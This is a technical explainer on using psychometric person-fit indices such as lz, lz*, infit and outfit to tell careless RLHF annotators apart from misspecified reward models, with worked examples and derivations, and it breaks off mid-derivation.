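# Telling an inconsistent human apart from an inadequate reward model using person-fit methods

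## Why one pattern of choices can have two explanations

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs to predict which ones people prefer. Developers train it on thousands of comparisons made by different annotators. In each comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training adjusts the model to make its scores agree with the picks. Developers then use the scores as the target for further training of the AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an engineer has to write the reward function by hand.

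Sometimes an annotator's choices fit the reward model badly. The annotator may have clicked through without reading, or may have judged carefully by a standard the reward model can't represent. The difference matters because carelessness is a reason to discard the data, while an inadequate model is a reason to build a better one. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has long dealt with a similar problem in tests and surveys. One of its tools is the person-fit index, which measures how unlikely a person's set of answers is under a given model. The index assumes that the model is adequate. That may be reasonable for exam questions, but it is uncertain for a reward model.

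### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models for language rest on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If response i has score rᵢ and response j has score rⱼ, the probability that an annotator picks i is

P(i over j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Zermelo worked out the formula in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

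To fit the scores, developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the network to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the penalty for each comparison as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model gives one response a 0.8 probability of being chosen, the penalty is 0.22 when the annotator picks that response and 1.61 when the annotator rejects it. Choices that contradict the model's prediction therefore affect the scores more than choices that match it, whatever the reason for them.

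If the formula gives a response a 0.8 probability of being chosen over another, one annotator in five may always reject it, or every annotator may reject it one time in five. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula for the first case. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the response with the larger sum, so the only randomness is in which annotator makes the choice. This derivation requires the differences between biases to follow a logistic distribution. The paper adds that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and each comparison has a random outcome.

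Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, group such cases under the term "hidden context", which means anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would always rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the other 20% always want to read about it. In the pooled data, the probability of choosing the other topic is 0.8, even though each user always makes the same choice. The same formalism also treats noise in a person's judgement as hidden context, and pooled choices don't distinguish it from the other kinds.

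### Hypothesis space, misspecification and inverse temperature

The hypothesis space of a reward model is the set of all reward functions it could learn. The model is misspecified when no function in that set matches the process that produced the choices. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, illustrate this with a household robot. Its owner pushes the arm down because she likes cups to stay close to the table, but the designers gave the robot no feature for distance from the table. The robot can shift its belief among the objectives it has and carefully track its uncertainty about them, but all of them are wrong.

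Reward models for language have far larger hypothesis spaces. The language model LLaMA 7B represents a prompt and response with 4,096 features (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), and at least one of them probably tracks something as simple as length. But such a model usually has no information about the judge. It receives a prompt and a response and returns one score, so the score cannot rise with length for one annotator and fall with length for another. When developers fit a model to everyone's choices together, it fits the average rater, and *PEBS* (2026) points out that this average corresponds to no individual annotator. The model is therefore normally somewhat misspecified for any particular person.

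*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the true reward lies outside the set of rewards the model can learn, the result depends on how often each pair occurred in the data, and training can reverse a preference.

A common way to allow for imperfect choosers is to multiply the gap by a number β, the inverse temperature:

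P(i over j) = σ(β(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows the annotator picks the higher-scoring response more often. When the scores differ by 1.39, the probability of picking the higher-scoring response is 0.67 at β = ½, 0.8 at β = 1, and 0.94 at β = 2.

Researchers attribute a low β either to the human or to the model. Liu and colleagues present β as a measure of the annotator's reliability or expertise, as is common in RLHF. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the objective, and they take a low value under every available objective as a sign that the hypothesis space lacks what the person cares about. Either interpretation can be wrong. Liu and colleagues consider a single β per annotator too restrictive, since a person may be reliable on one type of prompt and much less so on another. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may explain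 the human's input fairly well with a wrong objective and so mistake misspecification for slight noise.

### Annotators as test-takers

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of each answer from properties of the person and the item. In the simplest, which Rasch proposed in 1960, a respondent with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). In the two-parameter model, which Birnbaum introduced in 1968, the probability is σ(aθ + d), where d is the item's easiness and a, its discrimination, determines how sharply the item separates able respondents from less able ones. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews both models.

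*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the two-parameter model. More ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer (monotonicity), one trait is enough to describe a person (unidimensionality), and among people of equal ability, one answer doesn't help predict another (local independence). An annotator with a strong preference that the model leaves out violates unidimensionality and local independence.

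*Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) notes that the Rasch model can be viewed as a Bradley–Terry model in which people are compared only with items, never with each other. A Bradley–Terry model of the items can also be derived from the Rasch model. If a respondent got exactly one of two items right, the Rasch probability that it was item i is σ(bⱼ − bᵢ). The respondent's ability cancels out, leaving a Bradley–Terry comparison between the items. Hamilton and colleagues trace this link to Andrich in 1978.

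So we can treat an annotator as the respondent and a comparison as the item. An answer is "correct" when the annotator picks the response that the reward model scores higher. The β formula then matches the two-parameter model, with β as ability, the reward gap as discrimination, and d equal to zero. A pair with a wide gap works like an exam question that separates strong students from weak ones, while a pair with nearly equal scores gives almost no information about the annotator.

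Preference comparisons differ from exams in an important way, because they often have no answer key. A student who writes 7 for 3 + 5 is wrong whatever model the examiners use. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one user liking a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. In such cases, "ability" means only agreement with the reward model.

Annotators also don't all judge the same comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public arenas that rank whole chatbots, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in some open datasets, each annotator rates a subset of responses that nobody else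 rates. MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, has four labels per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of the four at random to imitate typical practice. It then has to sample all of an annotator's comparisons together, because sampling comparisons individually could leave an annotator with only one.

The biggest problem is that the rewards come from a model trained on the labels being checked. Examiners also estimate a question's difficulty from the answers, but on a large test thousands of people answer each question, so a few guessers barely change the estimate. When a pair has only one label, that label is the only direct evidence about the pair, and a large network can memorise it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models that memorise erroneous patterns from noisy labels. A careless annotator whose labels were used in training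 may therefore appear to fit the model well.

### Four sources of misfit

Misfit can have causes other than carelessness and a missing preference. It is useful to distinguish four sources, because each needs a different fix.

Random carelessness means answering without the effort to read and judge, so the picks are unrelated to the responses. It differs from the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, contrasts two simulated teachers. One follows Bradley–Terry and errs mostly on close pairs. The other always picks the better option, but the experimenters flip its label with a probability of 0.1 or 0.15, on easy pairs as often as on hard ones, which produces labels that no reward function can explain. The remedy for carelessness is to drop the annotator or give their labels less weight.

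An annotator with an unstable opinion may read carefully but has no settled view, so the answer depends on the wording or on whatever comes to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to support this point. In 1964 Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, the correlation between their answers was quite low on several issues. People also choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks response A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that random-utility models, which include Bradley–Terry, do not separate this case from having no preference at all. The remedy for unstable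 opinions is to ask a better question, with a clearer criterion or a way to abstain.

An annotator with a stable bias consistently departs from the task's standard, for example by preferring a fluent wrong answer because it sounds confident. Asking again does not help, because the annotator repeats the error. The bias has to be corrected for, for instance by checking facts separately. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises such errors as noise that depends on observable features of the options. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers an intermediate case, in which changes in the annotator's state during a session may systematically distort the labels.

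The remaining explanation is that the annotator has a competent preference that the reward model's hypothesis space does not contain. The annotator wants something definite and would stand by it on reflection. In that case, the developers should enlarge the model, either by adding a feature or by making the reward depend on who is judging.

Statistics probably can't distinguish an annotator's stable bias from a preference the reward model is missing, because both are repeatable and both can follow a visible feature of the responses. A single choice also doesn't show which criteria led to it, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) stresses. Length is the standard contested case. Many published methods remove its effect from rewards as a superficial cue, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many reward functions explain the same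 preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Whether a dislike of long answers is a bias or a preference depends on what the developers wanted annotators to judge, and somebody has to decide that. Sometimes the difference comes from how annotators read the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer with perfect consistency.

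Some wrong diagnoses do more harm than others. Suppose developers keep a careless annotator, and one label in ten is a coin flip. A true preference probability of 0.8 then appears as 0.77, and 0.6 as 0.59. The reward gaps shrink, but with enough data the order of the responses survives. Real errors are less evenly spread, however, and data on any one pair are scarce. *CleanRM* (2026) warns that training directly on noisy feedback biases the reward model and lets wrong preferences spread into the AI system. Liu and colleagues explain why optimisation can increase the damage: it favours the responses with the highest predicted reward, which tend to include those the reward model overrates. Enlarging the model to fit a careless annotator's labels makes this worse, because the extra capacity goes into fitting noise.

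Collecting more data of the same sort will not repair the damage done by discarding a competent minority. In the college example, the chatbot learns to leave out the Pell Grant. This omission is a marginal gain for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the money. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting on labels can under-represent sociodemographic groups. Methods in current use risk this mistake. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) infers one true preference per comparison from conflicting labels while estimating each annotator's reliability, so a consistent minority preference should lower an annotator's score much as guessing would.

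Correcting a supposed bias can also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model against a published reward model, the responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. If developers drop the people who wavered over a bad question, their replacements will face the same question. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

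### Ten pairs and two annotators

In an invented example, a reward model gives one response in each of ten pairs, the favoured response, a probability of 0.8. The favoured response is much longer than the other in pairs 6 to 10 but not in pairs 1 to 5, and the model has no length feature. Annotator A flips a coin for every pair. Annotator B reads everything and judges everything else as the model does, but dislikes long answers enough for length to override the rest. The table shows how often each annotator picks the favoured response.

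| | Pairs 1–5 | Pairs 6–10 (favoured response much longer) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under the model | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Annotator A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Annotator B | 5 | 0 | 5 |

B is plausible. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from real votes on pairs of chatbot responses, keeping pairs in which the voter rejected a response at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. These are separate votes, though, so they do not show that any one voter always rejects the longer response.

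An annotator who followed the model would side with it five times or fewer in only about 3% of such sets, so A and B look equally suspicious. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the ten choices gives 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, about one in 9,500, for either annotator's sequence of picks. Estimating β gives zero, the value for pure chance, for both annotators, because each sided with the model exactly half of the time. That estimate is correct for A but badly wrong for B, whose every choice is predictable.

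The two rows differ only in where the disagreements fall, and the difference shows up only if someone sorts the pairs by length. A fair coin is as likely to produce B's exact sequence of picks as A's, since any particular sequence of ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The counts in the table are not equally likely, because 100 of the 1,024 sequences give A's three and two, and only one gives B's five and none. But nobody would count the picks this way without already suspecting that length matters, and that rival explanation is what makes B's row evidence. An annotator who shares the model's other preferences but strongly dislikes long answers would produce B's row nearly every time and A's row hardly ever.

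## How person-fit indices are calculated

Person-fit indices come from educational testing, where examiners worry about scores that do not reflect what an examinee knows. *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices* (Drasgow, Levine and Williams, 1984) introduced lz and listed several ways this can happen. An examinee may copy from a much brighter neighbour, put the eleventh answer in the tenth space and carry on from there, or interpret several very easy items creatively and reach well-reasoned answers that don't match the key. All of these examinees tend to fail easy items and pass hard ones, and person-fit indices differ mainly in how they measure that tendency.

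### Guttman errors and HT

The simplest index, G, is the number of Guttman errors in a respondent's answers. A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the respondent failed the easier item and passed the harder one. An item counts as easier if a larger share of respondents passed it.

Suppose a respondent passes three items out of five. If those are the three easiest, G is 0. If they are the first, third and fourth easiest, G is 2, because the respondent failed the second item and passed two harder ones. If they are the three hardest, G is 6. For a respondent who passes S items out of I, G can be at most S(I − S), so the maximum depends on the total score. *Package 'PerFit'* (Tendeiro, 2025), the manual for a set of person-fit programs in the statistical language R, describes a normed version that divides G by this maximum. The normed values for the three patterns are 0, 0.33 and 1.

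HT, which Sijtsma proposed in 1986, is the covariance between a respondent's item scores (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and the number of other people who passed each item, divided by the largest covariance that the totals allow. Say ten other people took four items, made no Guttman errors, and 9, 7, 5 and 3 of them passed. A respondent who passes only the two easiest items has an HT of 1. Passing only the first and third gives 0.5, only the second and third gives 0, and only the two hardest gives −1. An HT of 0 means the respondent's answers are unrelated to which items other people found easy. Low values suggest aberrant answers.

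An analyst also needs a cutoff for the index. Tendeiro's package simulates 1,000 sets of answers from respondents who fit the model, calculates the index for each set, and places the cutoff so that only the most extreme 5%, for example, lie beyond it.

G and HT need no estimate of ability and no formula for how people answer, which makes them attractive when the reward model is in doubt. But they need many people to answer the same items, which rarely happens in preference data. Developers could instead order the pairs by reward gap, counting wide gaps as easy items, although G would then depend on the reward model. HT is usable when each pair has several labels, but it compares the annotator with the other annotators, so someone with a consistent minority taste would tend to score low however good the reward model was.

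### Infit and outfit

The remaining indices start from a model's probabilities. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the respondent passes item i and 0 otherwise, and let Pᵢ be the model's probability of a pass. The residual is Xᵢ − Pᵢ. Infit and outfit, which are standard in work with the Rasch model, compare the squared residuals with their expected size, Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ):

outfit = (1/n) Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)² / [Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)]

infit = Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)² / Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

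Both should be near 1 when the answers vary as much as the model predicts. Higher values mean more surprises than expected. Values well below 1 mean the answers are too predictable. Rasch analysts also count this as misfit because it makes differences between people and between items look larger than they are.

Outfit computes the ratio for each item, so one very unexpected answer can dominate it. Failing an item with a pass probability of 0.95 adds 19 to the sum, while failing one with a probability of 0.8 adds 4. In a set of twenty comparisons, a single misclick on an obvious pair would raise a careful annotator's outfit by almost a point. Infit divides once, at the end, so it reacts much less to such an answer.

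Psychometricians disagree about what person-fit indices are for. In a 2001 review, Meijer and Sijtsma criticised infit and outfit because these indices do not reflect how probable a set of answers is. *Person Fit Statistics*, a reply from the Rasch school, accepts the point but doubts its relevance, because the probability of a set of answers does not settle whether it is misleading. The reply argues for an index of how much misfit disturbs the estimated measures. Developers might well agree, since an annotator's odd answers do harm only by changing the rewards. But the indices psychometricians have studied most closely measure improbability.

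### The standardized log-likelihood

The obvious measure of improbability is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of a person's answers together:

l = Σ [Xᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Xᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)]

The log-likelihood is a poor index on its own, because its normal level depends on the items and on the respondent's ability. An answer adds −0.69 on average when P is 0.5, −0.50 when P is 0.8 and −0.20 when P is 0.95. An annotator whose pairs are all close would therefore get a low log-likelihood without doing anything odd. Drasgow and colleagues found this problem in data from 464 people who took the verbal section of the SAT, the US college admission test, in April 1975. The average log-likelihood was about −36 for the least able, fell to about −42 for those somewhat more able, then rose again with ability. A fixed cutoff would have flagged people at certain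 ability levels as well as people with odd answers.

Their remedy was to subtract the expected value and divide by the standard deviation. Each term of the log-likelihood can also take the form Xᵢ log(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)) + log(1 − Pᵢ). To get the expected value, replace Xᵢ with Pᵢ. Subtracting one from the other cancels the last part and leaves a weighted sum of residuals:

W = l − E(l) = Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ, where wᵢ = log(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)).

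A single pass-or-fail answer has variance Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). If the answers are independent, the variances add up, so

lz = W / √( Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) ).

If the model is right and the test is long, lz follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Only low values indicate misfit. A cutoff of −1.645 should wrongly flag 5% of people who fit the model, and a cutoff of −2.33 should flag 1%.

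In the β formula, P is σ(β × gap), and log(P/(1 − P)) undoes σ, so each weight is β times the reward gap. With β at 1, rejecting the favoured response contributes −2.86 to W when the gap is 3, and only −0.11 when the gap is 0.2. So disagreements hardly affect lz on close pairs, where anyone might choose either response, but affect it a lot on pairs where the reward model strongly favours one response. This suits a search for inattention, but an annotator who cares about something the model leaves out may also reject a response that the model strongly favours.

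Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, treats lz as part of a large family of indices that are all weighted sums of residuals and differ only in their weights. Infit and outfit, which use squared residuals, also belong to this family. Because Xᵢ can only be 0 or 1, the squared residual minus its expected value equals (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)(1 − 2Pᵢ), which is again a residual times a weight. The choice of weights matters in practice. *Lz*, a short critique of the index's reputation as an all-purpose tool, quotes Klauer's 1995 warning that any index is biased towards detecting some deviations and against detecting others.

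### Why an estimated trait needs a correction

The calculation so far assumes that the respondent's ability θ is known. On a real test, the analyst has to replace it with an estimate θ̂, often the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value that makes the respondent's answers most probable. This hides part of the misfit, because if a respondent fails several items through bad luck, the estimate drops and the failures look less surprising. The index therefore varies less than the standard normal distribution, and the usual cutoffs flag too few people. *Asymptotically Corrected Person Fit Statistics for Multidimensional Constructs with Simple Structure* (Hong, Lin and Cheng, 2021) points out that this also reduces the power to detect misfit.

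A longer test does not solve the problem. Write Pᵢ′ for the rate at which the probability of a pass rises with ability. For a long test,

W(θ̂) ≈ W(θ) − (θ̂ − θ) Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ.

The estimation error θ̂ − θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of items n grows, but the sum that multiplies it grows in proportion to n. Their product grows like √n, as does W, so the disturbance never becomes negligible relative to W.

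Snijders worked out the right standardization in 2001, and the corrected index is lz*. He stated a set of adjusted weights and proved that they work, without deriving them. Sinharay supplies a more direct derivation, in a version of October 2026 that corrects an error in the journal article. It begins by expressing the estimation error itself through the residuals:

θ̂ − θ ≈ (1/I) Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)rᵢ, where rᵢ = Pᵢ′ / [Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)].

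Here I is the Fisher information, Σ (Pᵢ′)² / [Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)], which measures how precisely the test can locate the respondent's ability. Putting this expression into the previous one gives

W(θ̂) ≈ Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)(wᵢ − c rᵢ), where c = (1/I) Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ.

This is another weighted sum of residuals. The new weights leave out whatever a mere change in ability could have produced. Since the answers are independent, the variances add up as before, and after some cancelling they come to

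Var W(θ̂) ≈ Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − (1/I)(Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ)².

The first term is the variance that lz uses. The second is a square divided by a positive number, so subtracting it can only make the variance smaller. This explains the shrinkage that earlier researchers had seen in simulations. lz* is W(θ̂) divided by the square root of the smaller variance, with every quantity calculated at θ̂.

The correction can have a large effect. Suppose a respondent to a Rasch test has a 0.9 chance of passing each of ten easy items and a 0.6 chance of passing each of ten harder ones. The respondent passes seven easy items and eight harder ones. The total of 15 equals the expected score at this ability, so the ability estimate doesn't change, but the respondent has passed fewer easy items and more harder ones than expected. W is −3.58. The uncorrected variance is 4.74, which gives an lz of −1.65, right at the 5% cutoff.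 The corrected variance is 2.10, which gives an lz* of −2.47, a value that fewer than 1% of respondents who fit the model should reach.

The shrinkage is smaller when a test has as many hard items as easy ones for the respondent. Items with P below 0.5 have negative weights, so the terms in Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ partly cancel. Sinharay uses this to explain why, in Snijders's results, the corrected variance fell further below the uncorrected one as ability rose from average to high.

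One equation in Snijders's article gives W(θ̂) a nonzero mean for some ways of estimating ability. Textbooks and software, including Tendeiro's package, adopted this adjustment for a nonzero mean. Sinharay shows that the mean is zero for long tests, so the adjustment is unnecessary, and that on short tests it can raise the false alarm rate. In simulated 12-item tests with one common estimator (weighted likelihood), a nominal 1% cutoff wrongly flagged 1.6% of examinees with the adjustment and 1.2% without it.

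### The ten pairs again

In the ten-pair example, the reward model gave every favoured response a probability of 0.8, and annotator A (the coin-flipper) and annotator B (who dislikes long answers) each sided with it five times. The rewards and β are fixed in advance, so there is no trait to estimate and plain lz is the right index. (Fitting β to each annotator's own choices would force W to zero.) Each pair has the same weight, log 4, which appears above and below the line and cancels. What remains is the number of agreements, minus the expected number, divided by its standard deviation:

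lz = (5 − 8) / √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2) = −3 / √1.6 = −2.37.

The result is the same for both annotators and falls below either cutoff, so the index flags both. Infit and outfit are 2.1 for both. The Guttman count is zero for both if the reward model orders the pairs, because no pair is easier than any other. Different weights would not separate the annotators either, because any weight that depends only on the model's probabilities must be the same for all ten pairs, which reduces the index to a count of agreements. With unequal reward gaps the two scores would usually differ, but the difference would depend only on whether each annotator's disagreements fell on wide or narrow gaps.

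Ten pairs are also too few for the normal curve to be accurate. It puts the chance of a score this low at 0.9%, while the exact chance of five or fewer agreements is 3.3%. The distribution is lopsided: an annotator who agrees with the model every time gets only +1.58, while one who never agrees gets −6.32. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, compare several ways of allowing for this skewness. The one they prefer for strict cutoffs, based on the Cornish–Fisher expansion, changes the index to

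lz − γ(lz² − 1)/12,

where γ is the skewness of W under the model. In the ten pairs γ is −0.47, so the index moves from −2.37 to −2.19 and the estimated chance from 0.9% to 1.4%. Both annotators remain flagged at 5% but no longer at 1%. The correction still falls short of the exact figure, partly because ten pairs allow only eleven different scores and a smooth curve cannot follow the steps. For a set this small it is easier to calculate the exact chance.

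When ability is estimated and the test is short, both problems occur, so Gorney and colleagues apply the same skewness correction to lz*. They recommend the correction for any cutoff stricter than 10% and lz* without it otherwise. Their lz* still includes the adjustment to the mean that Sinharay later found unnecessary.

### What a low score rejects

All these results assume that the item parameters are known, that the answers are independent once the trait is fixed, and that the model is correct. Each assumption is harder to defend for a reward model than for an exam.

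Drasgow and colleagues estimated the properties of 85 SAT items from the answers of 3,000 examinees, enough data to treat the estimates fairly safely as known values. Reward gaps are less certain, because developers may have used the labels under examination to estimate them. Developers can remove that circularity by calculating the rewards without the annotator's labels, but then they have even less evidence about the pairs.

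The independence assumption can fail even when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to the favoured response in pairs 6 to 10 because four annotators in five always accept the much longer response and the fifth always rejects it. On pairs 1 to 5, everyone follows the model. The 0.8 is correct for each of pairs 6 to 10, since 80% of annotators do pick the favoured response. But annotators in the minority agree with the model on only five of the ten pairs, so a 5% cutoff flags all of them and almost nobody else, even though none of them has been careless. The variance formula is wrong here because it treats five choices that reflect the same preference as independent.

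Hong and colleagues extend lz* to tests that measure several traits at once and to items with more than two possible answers, such as rating scales. Adding a separate trait for length might fix the example, if someone knew to include it. Hong and colleagues' variance formula still requires responses to be independent given all the traits in the model, so an omitted trait would cause the same problem.

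The third assumption includes the other two in a way, and psychometricians do not take it for granted. Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The Use of the lz and lz\* Person-Fit Statistics*, argue that analysts should check whether the model fits the data in general before assessing any one person. They consider the right distribution only a first step towards practical use. Simulations in *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* show that the wrong model can make the false alarm rate far too high for people at particular trait levels.

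The null hypothesis behind lz is therefore that this person and this model agree. A low score is evidence against that agreement, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong, because a residual is the difference between a choice and a probability, and either could be mistaken. Examiners usually blame the examinee, based on evidence from outside the index: an answer key and thousands of other people whose answers the model fits. Even so, an examinee who interpreted easy items creatively could get the same score as one who copied. Developers of a reward model have much weaker grounds for blaming the person.

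Sinharay advises against using these indices alone to detect test fraud, and suggests combining them with seating charts, video or follow-up interviews. Sinharay also notes that these indices test for misfit of any kind, so a more specific test may have more power when the analyst has a particular violation in mind. One such test checks whether a person's ability is the same on two sets of items. A rough version for the ten pairs calculates lz separately for the pairs with and without a much longer favoured response. Annotator A then gets −2.24 and −1.12, which differ by less than one standard error. Annotator B gets −4.47 and +1.12, which differ by about four standard errors.

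## What mathematical analysis says can be separated

The ten-pair calculation fixed β at 1. Developers who treat β as an annotator's reliability may prefer to estimate it from the annotator's own choices, as examiners estimate ability from an exam. Estimating β this way makes lz useless, which can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

### Estimating β from the same choices

Take the rewards as fixed, and write gᵢ for the reward gap in pair i, so that Pᵢ = σ(βgᵢ). As β changes, the log-likelihood of the annotator's choices changes at the rate Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)gᵢ. The maximum likelihood estimate β̂ is the value that brings this rate to zero:

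Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)gᵢ = 0.

Each weight wᵢ in lz is β̂gᵢ, so its numerator is

W = Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)β̂gᵢ = β̂ × 0 = 0.

Every annotator with a finite, nonzero β̂ gets an lz of exactly zero, whatever they chose.

The corrected index lz* fares worse because it is undefined under the β formula. In Sinharay's derivation, the correction subtracts c rᵢ from each weight, where rᵢ = Pᵢ′ / [Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)]. Under the β formula, Pᵢ′ = gᵢPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), so rᵢ = gᵢ and c = β̂. Each adjusted weight is then β̂gᵢ − β̂gᵢ = 0. The corrected variance is also zero, so lz* is zero divided by zero, and any value a program prints is one rounding error divided by another. Adding a prior that pulls β̂ towards typical values makes W nonzero, but W then depends only on β̂ and adds no information beyond it.

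Exams don't have this problem because their questions differ in easiness as well as discrimination. In the two-parameter model, wᵢ is aᵢθ + dᵢ and rᵢ is aᵢ. Fitting θ removes the part of the residuals that lines up with a, and lz* measures the part that lines up with d. The β formula has no d term, so there is no corresponding part for lz* to measure.

*Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression* (2013) warns more generally that the deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood, is of little help in judging fit, because after fitting it depends on the data only through the fitted probabilities.

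Suppose two annotators each judge fifteen pairs with a gap of 1 and five with a gap of 3. One rejects the favoured response only in two of the wide-gap pairs, and the other only in six of the narrow-gap pairs. The rejected gaps add up to 6 in both cases, so both annotators get a β̂ of 0.78 and a log-likelihood of −10.8. Yet the first annotator twice rejected a response that the fitted model gave a 0.91 chance of being chosen. The second annotator's six rejections are close to the four or five that the model predicts for the narrow-gap pairs.

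Some indices distinguish these two. Outfit is 1.41 for the first and 0.89 for the second. The Guttman count, with pairs ordered by gap, is 30 for the first and 0 for the second. Infit reverses the order, at 0.87 and 1.04. This is because its weights level off as the gap widens while outfit's climb steeply, and β̂ has already absorbed anything proportional to the gap. In general, a weighted sum of residuals keeps some information if its weights are not proportional to the gap. HT also keeps some because it doesn't use β.

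Simulated cutoffs for outfit are safer than cutoffs taken from the usual chi-square distribution. Outfit multiplied by the number of pairs is Pearson's chi-square statistic, and *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) points out that the usual chi-square distribution is invalid when each case has only one answer.

In the ten-pair example, all the gaps are equal, and β̂ is zero for both the coin-flipper A and the length-averse B. Infit and outfit, which were 2.1 with β fixed, become exactly 1 for both when β is fitted. Only an index that uses something besides the gap can separate A from B. One such index sums the residuals over the five pairs whose favoured response is much longer. After allowing for the fitted β, this sum is −0.6 standard errors for A and −3.2 for B.

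Developers can avoid the problem by taking β from elsewhere. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that earlier methods set β globally, by type of feedback, or by the annotator's expertise. If developers fit one β to all annotators' choices, the W values sum to zero across the group, so lz ranks each annotator relative to the others.

With an individual β, though, A no longer looks odd. Anything suspicious about A is now reflected in the estimate β̂, and the developers have to work out what a low value means.

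### A missing feature and extra noise

A probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, gives an exact answer. Suppose an annotator picks the favoured response whenever

βg + γf + ε > 0.

Here ε is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and f is the difference between the two responses on a feature that the reward model lacks. Let f follow a standard normal distribution across pairs, independently of g. The weight γ is how much the annotator cares about that feature.

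The reward model has only g to go on. From its side, γf + ε is a single normal quantity with variance 1 + γ², so

P(favoured response) = Φ(βg / √(1 + γ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The missing feature shrinks the reward coefficient by a factor of 1/√(1 + γ²). Now take an annotator who cares about nothing beyond the modelled reward but whose noise has a standard deviation of √(1 + γ²). The formula is identical. If each pair appears once, the two annotators produce the same distribution of answers at every gap, and no number of answers and no index calculated from them and the gaps can separate the two.

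The match is exact only under those assumptions. A feature with two values, such as "much longer or not", slightly changes the shape of the choice curve, and a feature correlated with the gap distorts the reward coefficient instead of just shrinking it. These effects could be hard to detect in a few dozen answers. The developers can look for f directly only if they can measure it, which requires having already guessed what is missing.

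Showing the same pair twice breaks the equivalence, because the noise changes between showings while f stays the same. For a pair with equal modelled rewards, the two sums γf + ε have a correlation of ρ = γ²/(1 + γ²), and a standard result for correlated normal variables gives the chance that both have the same sign:

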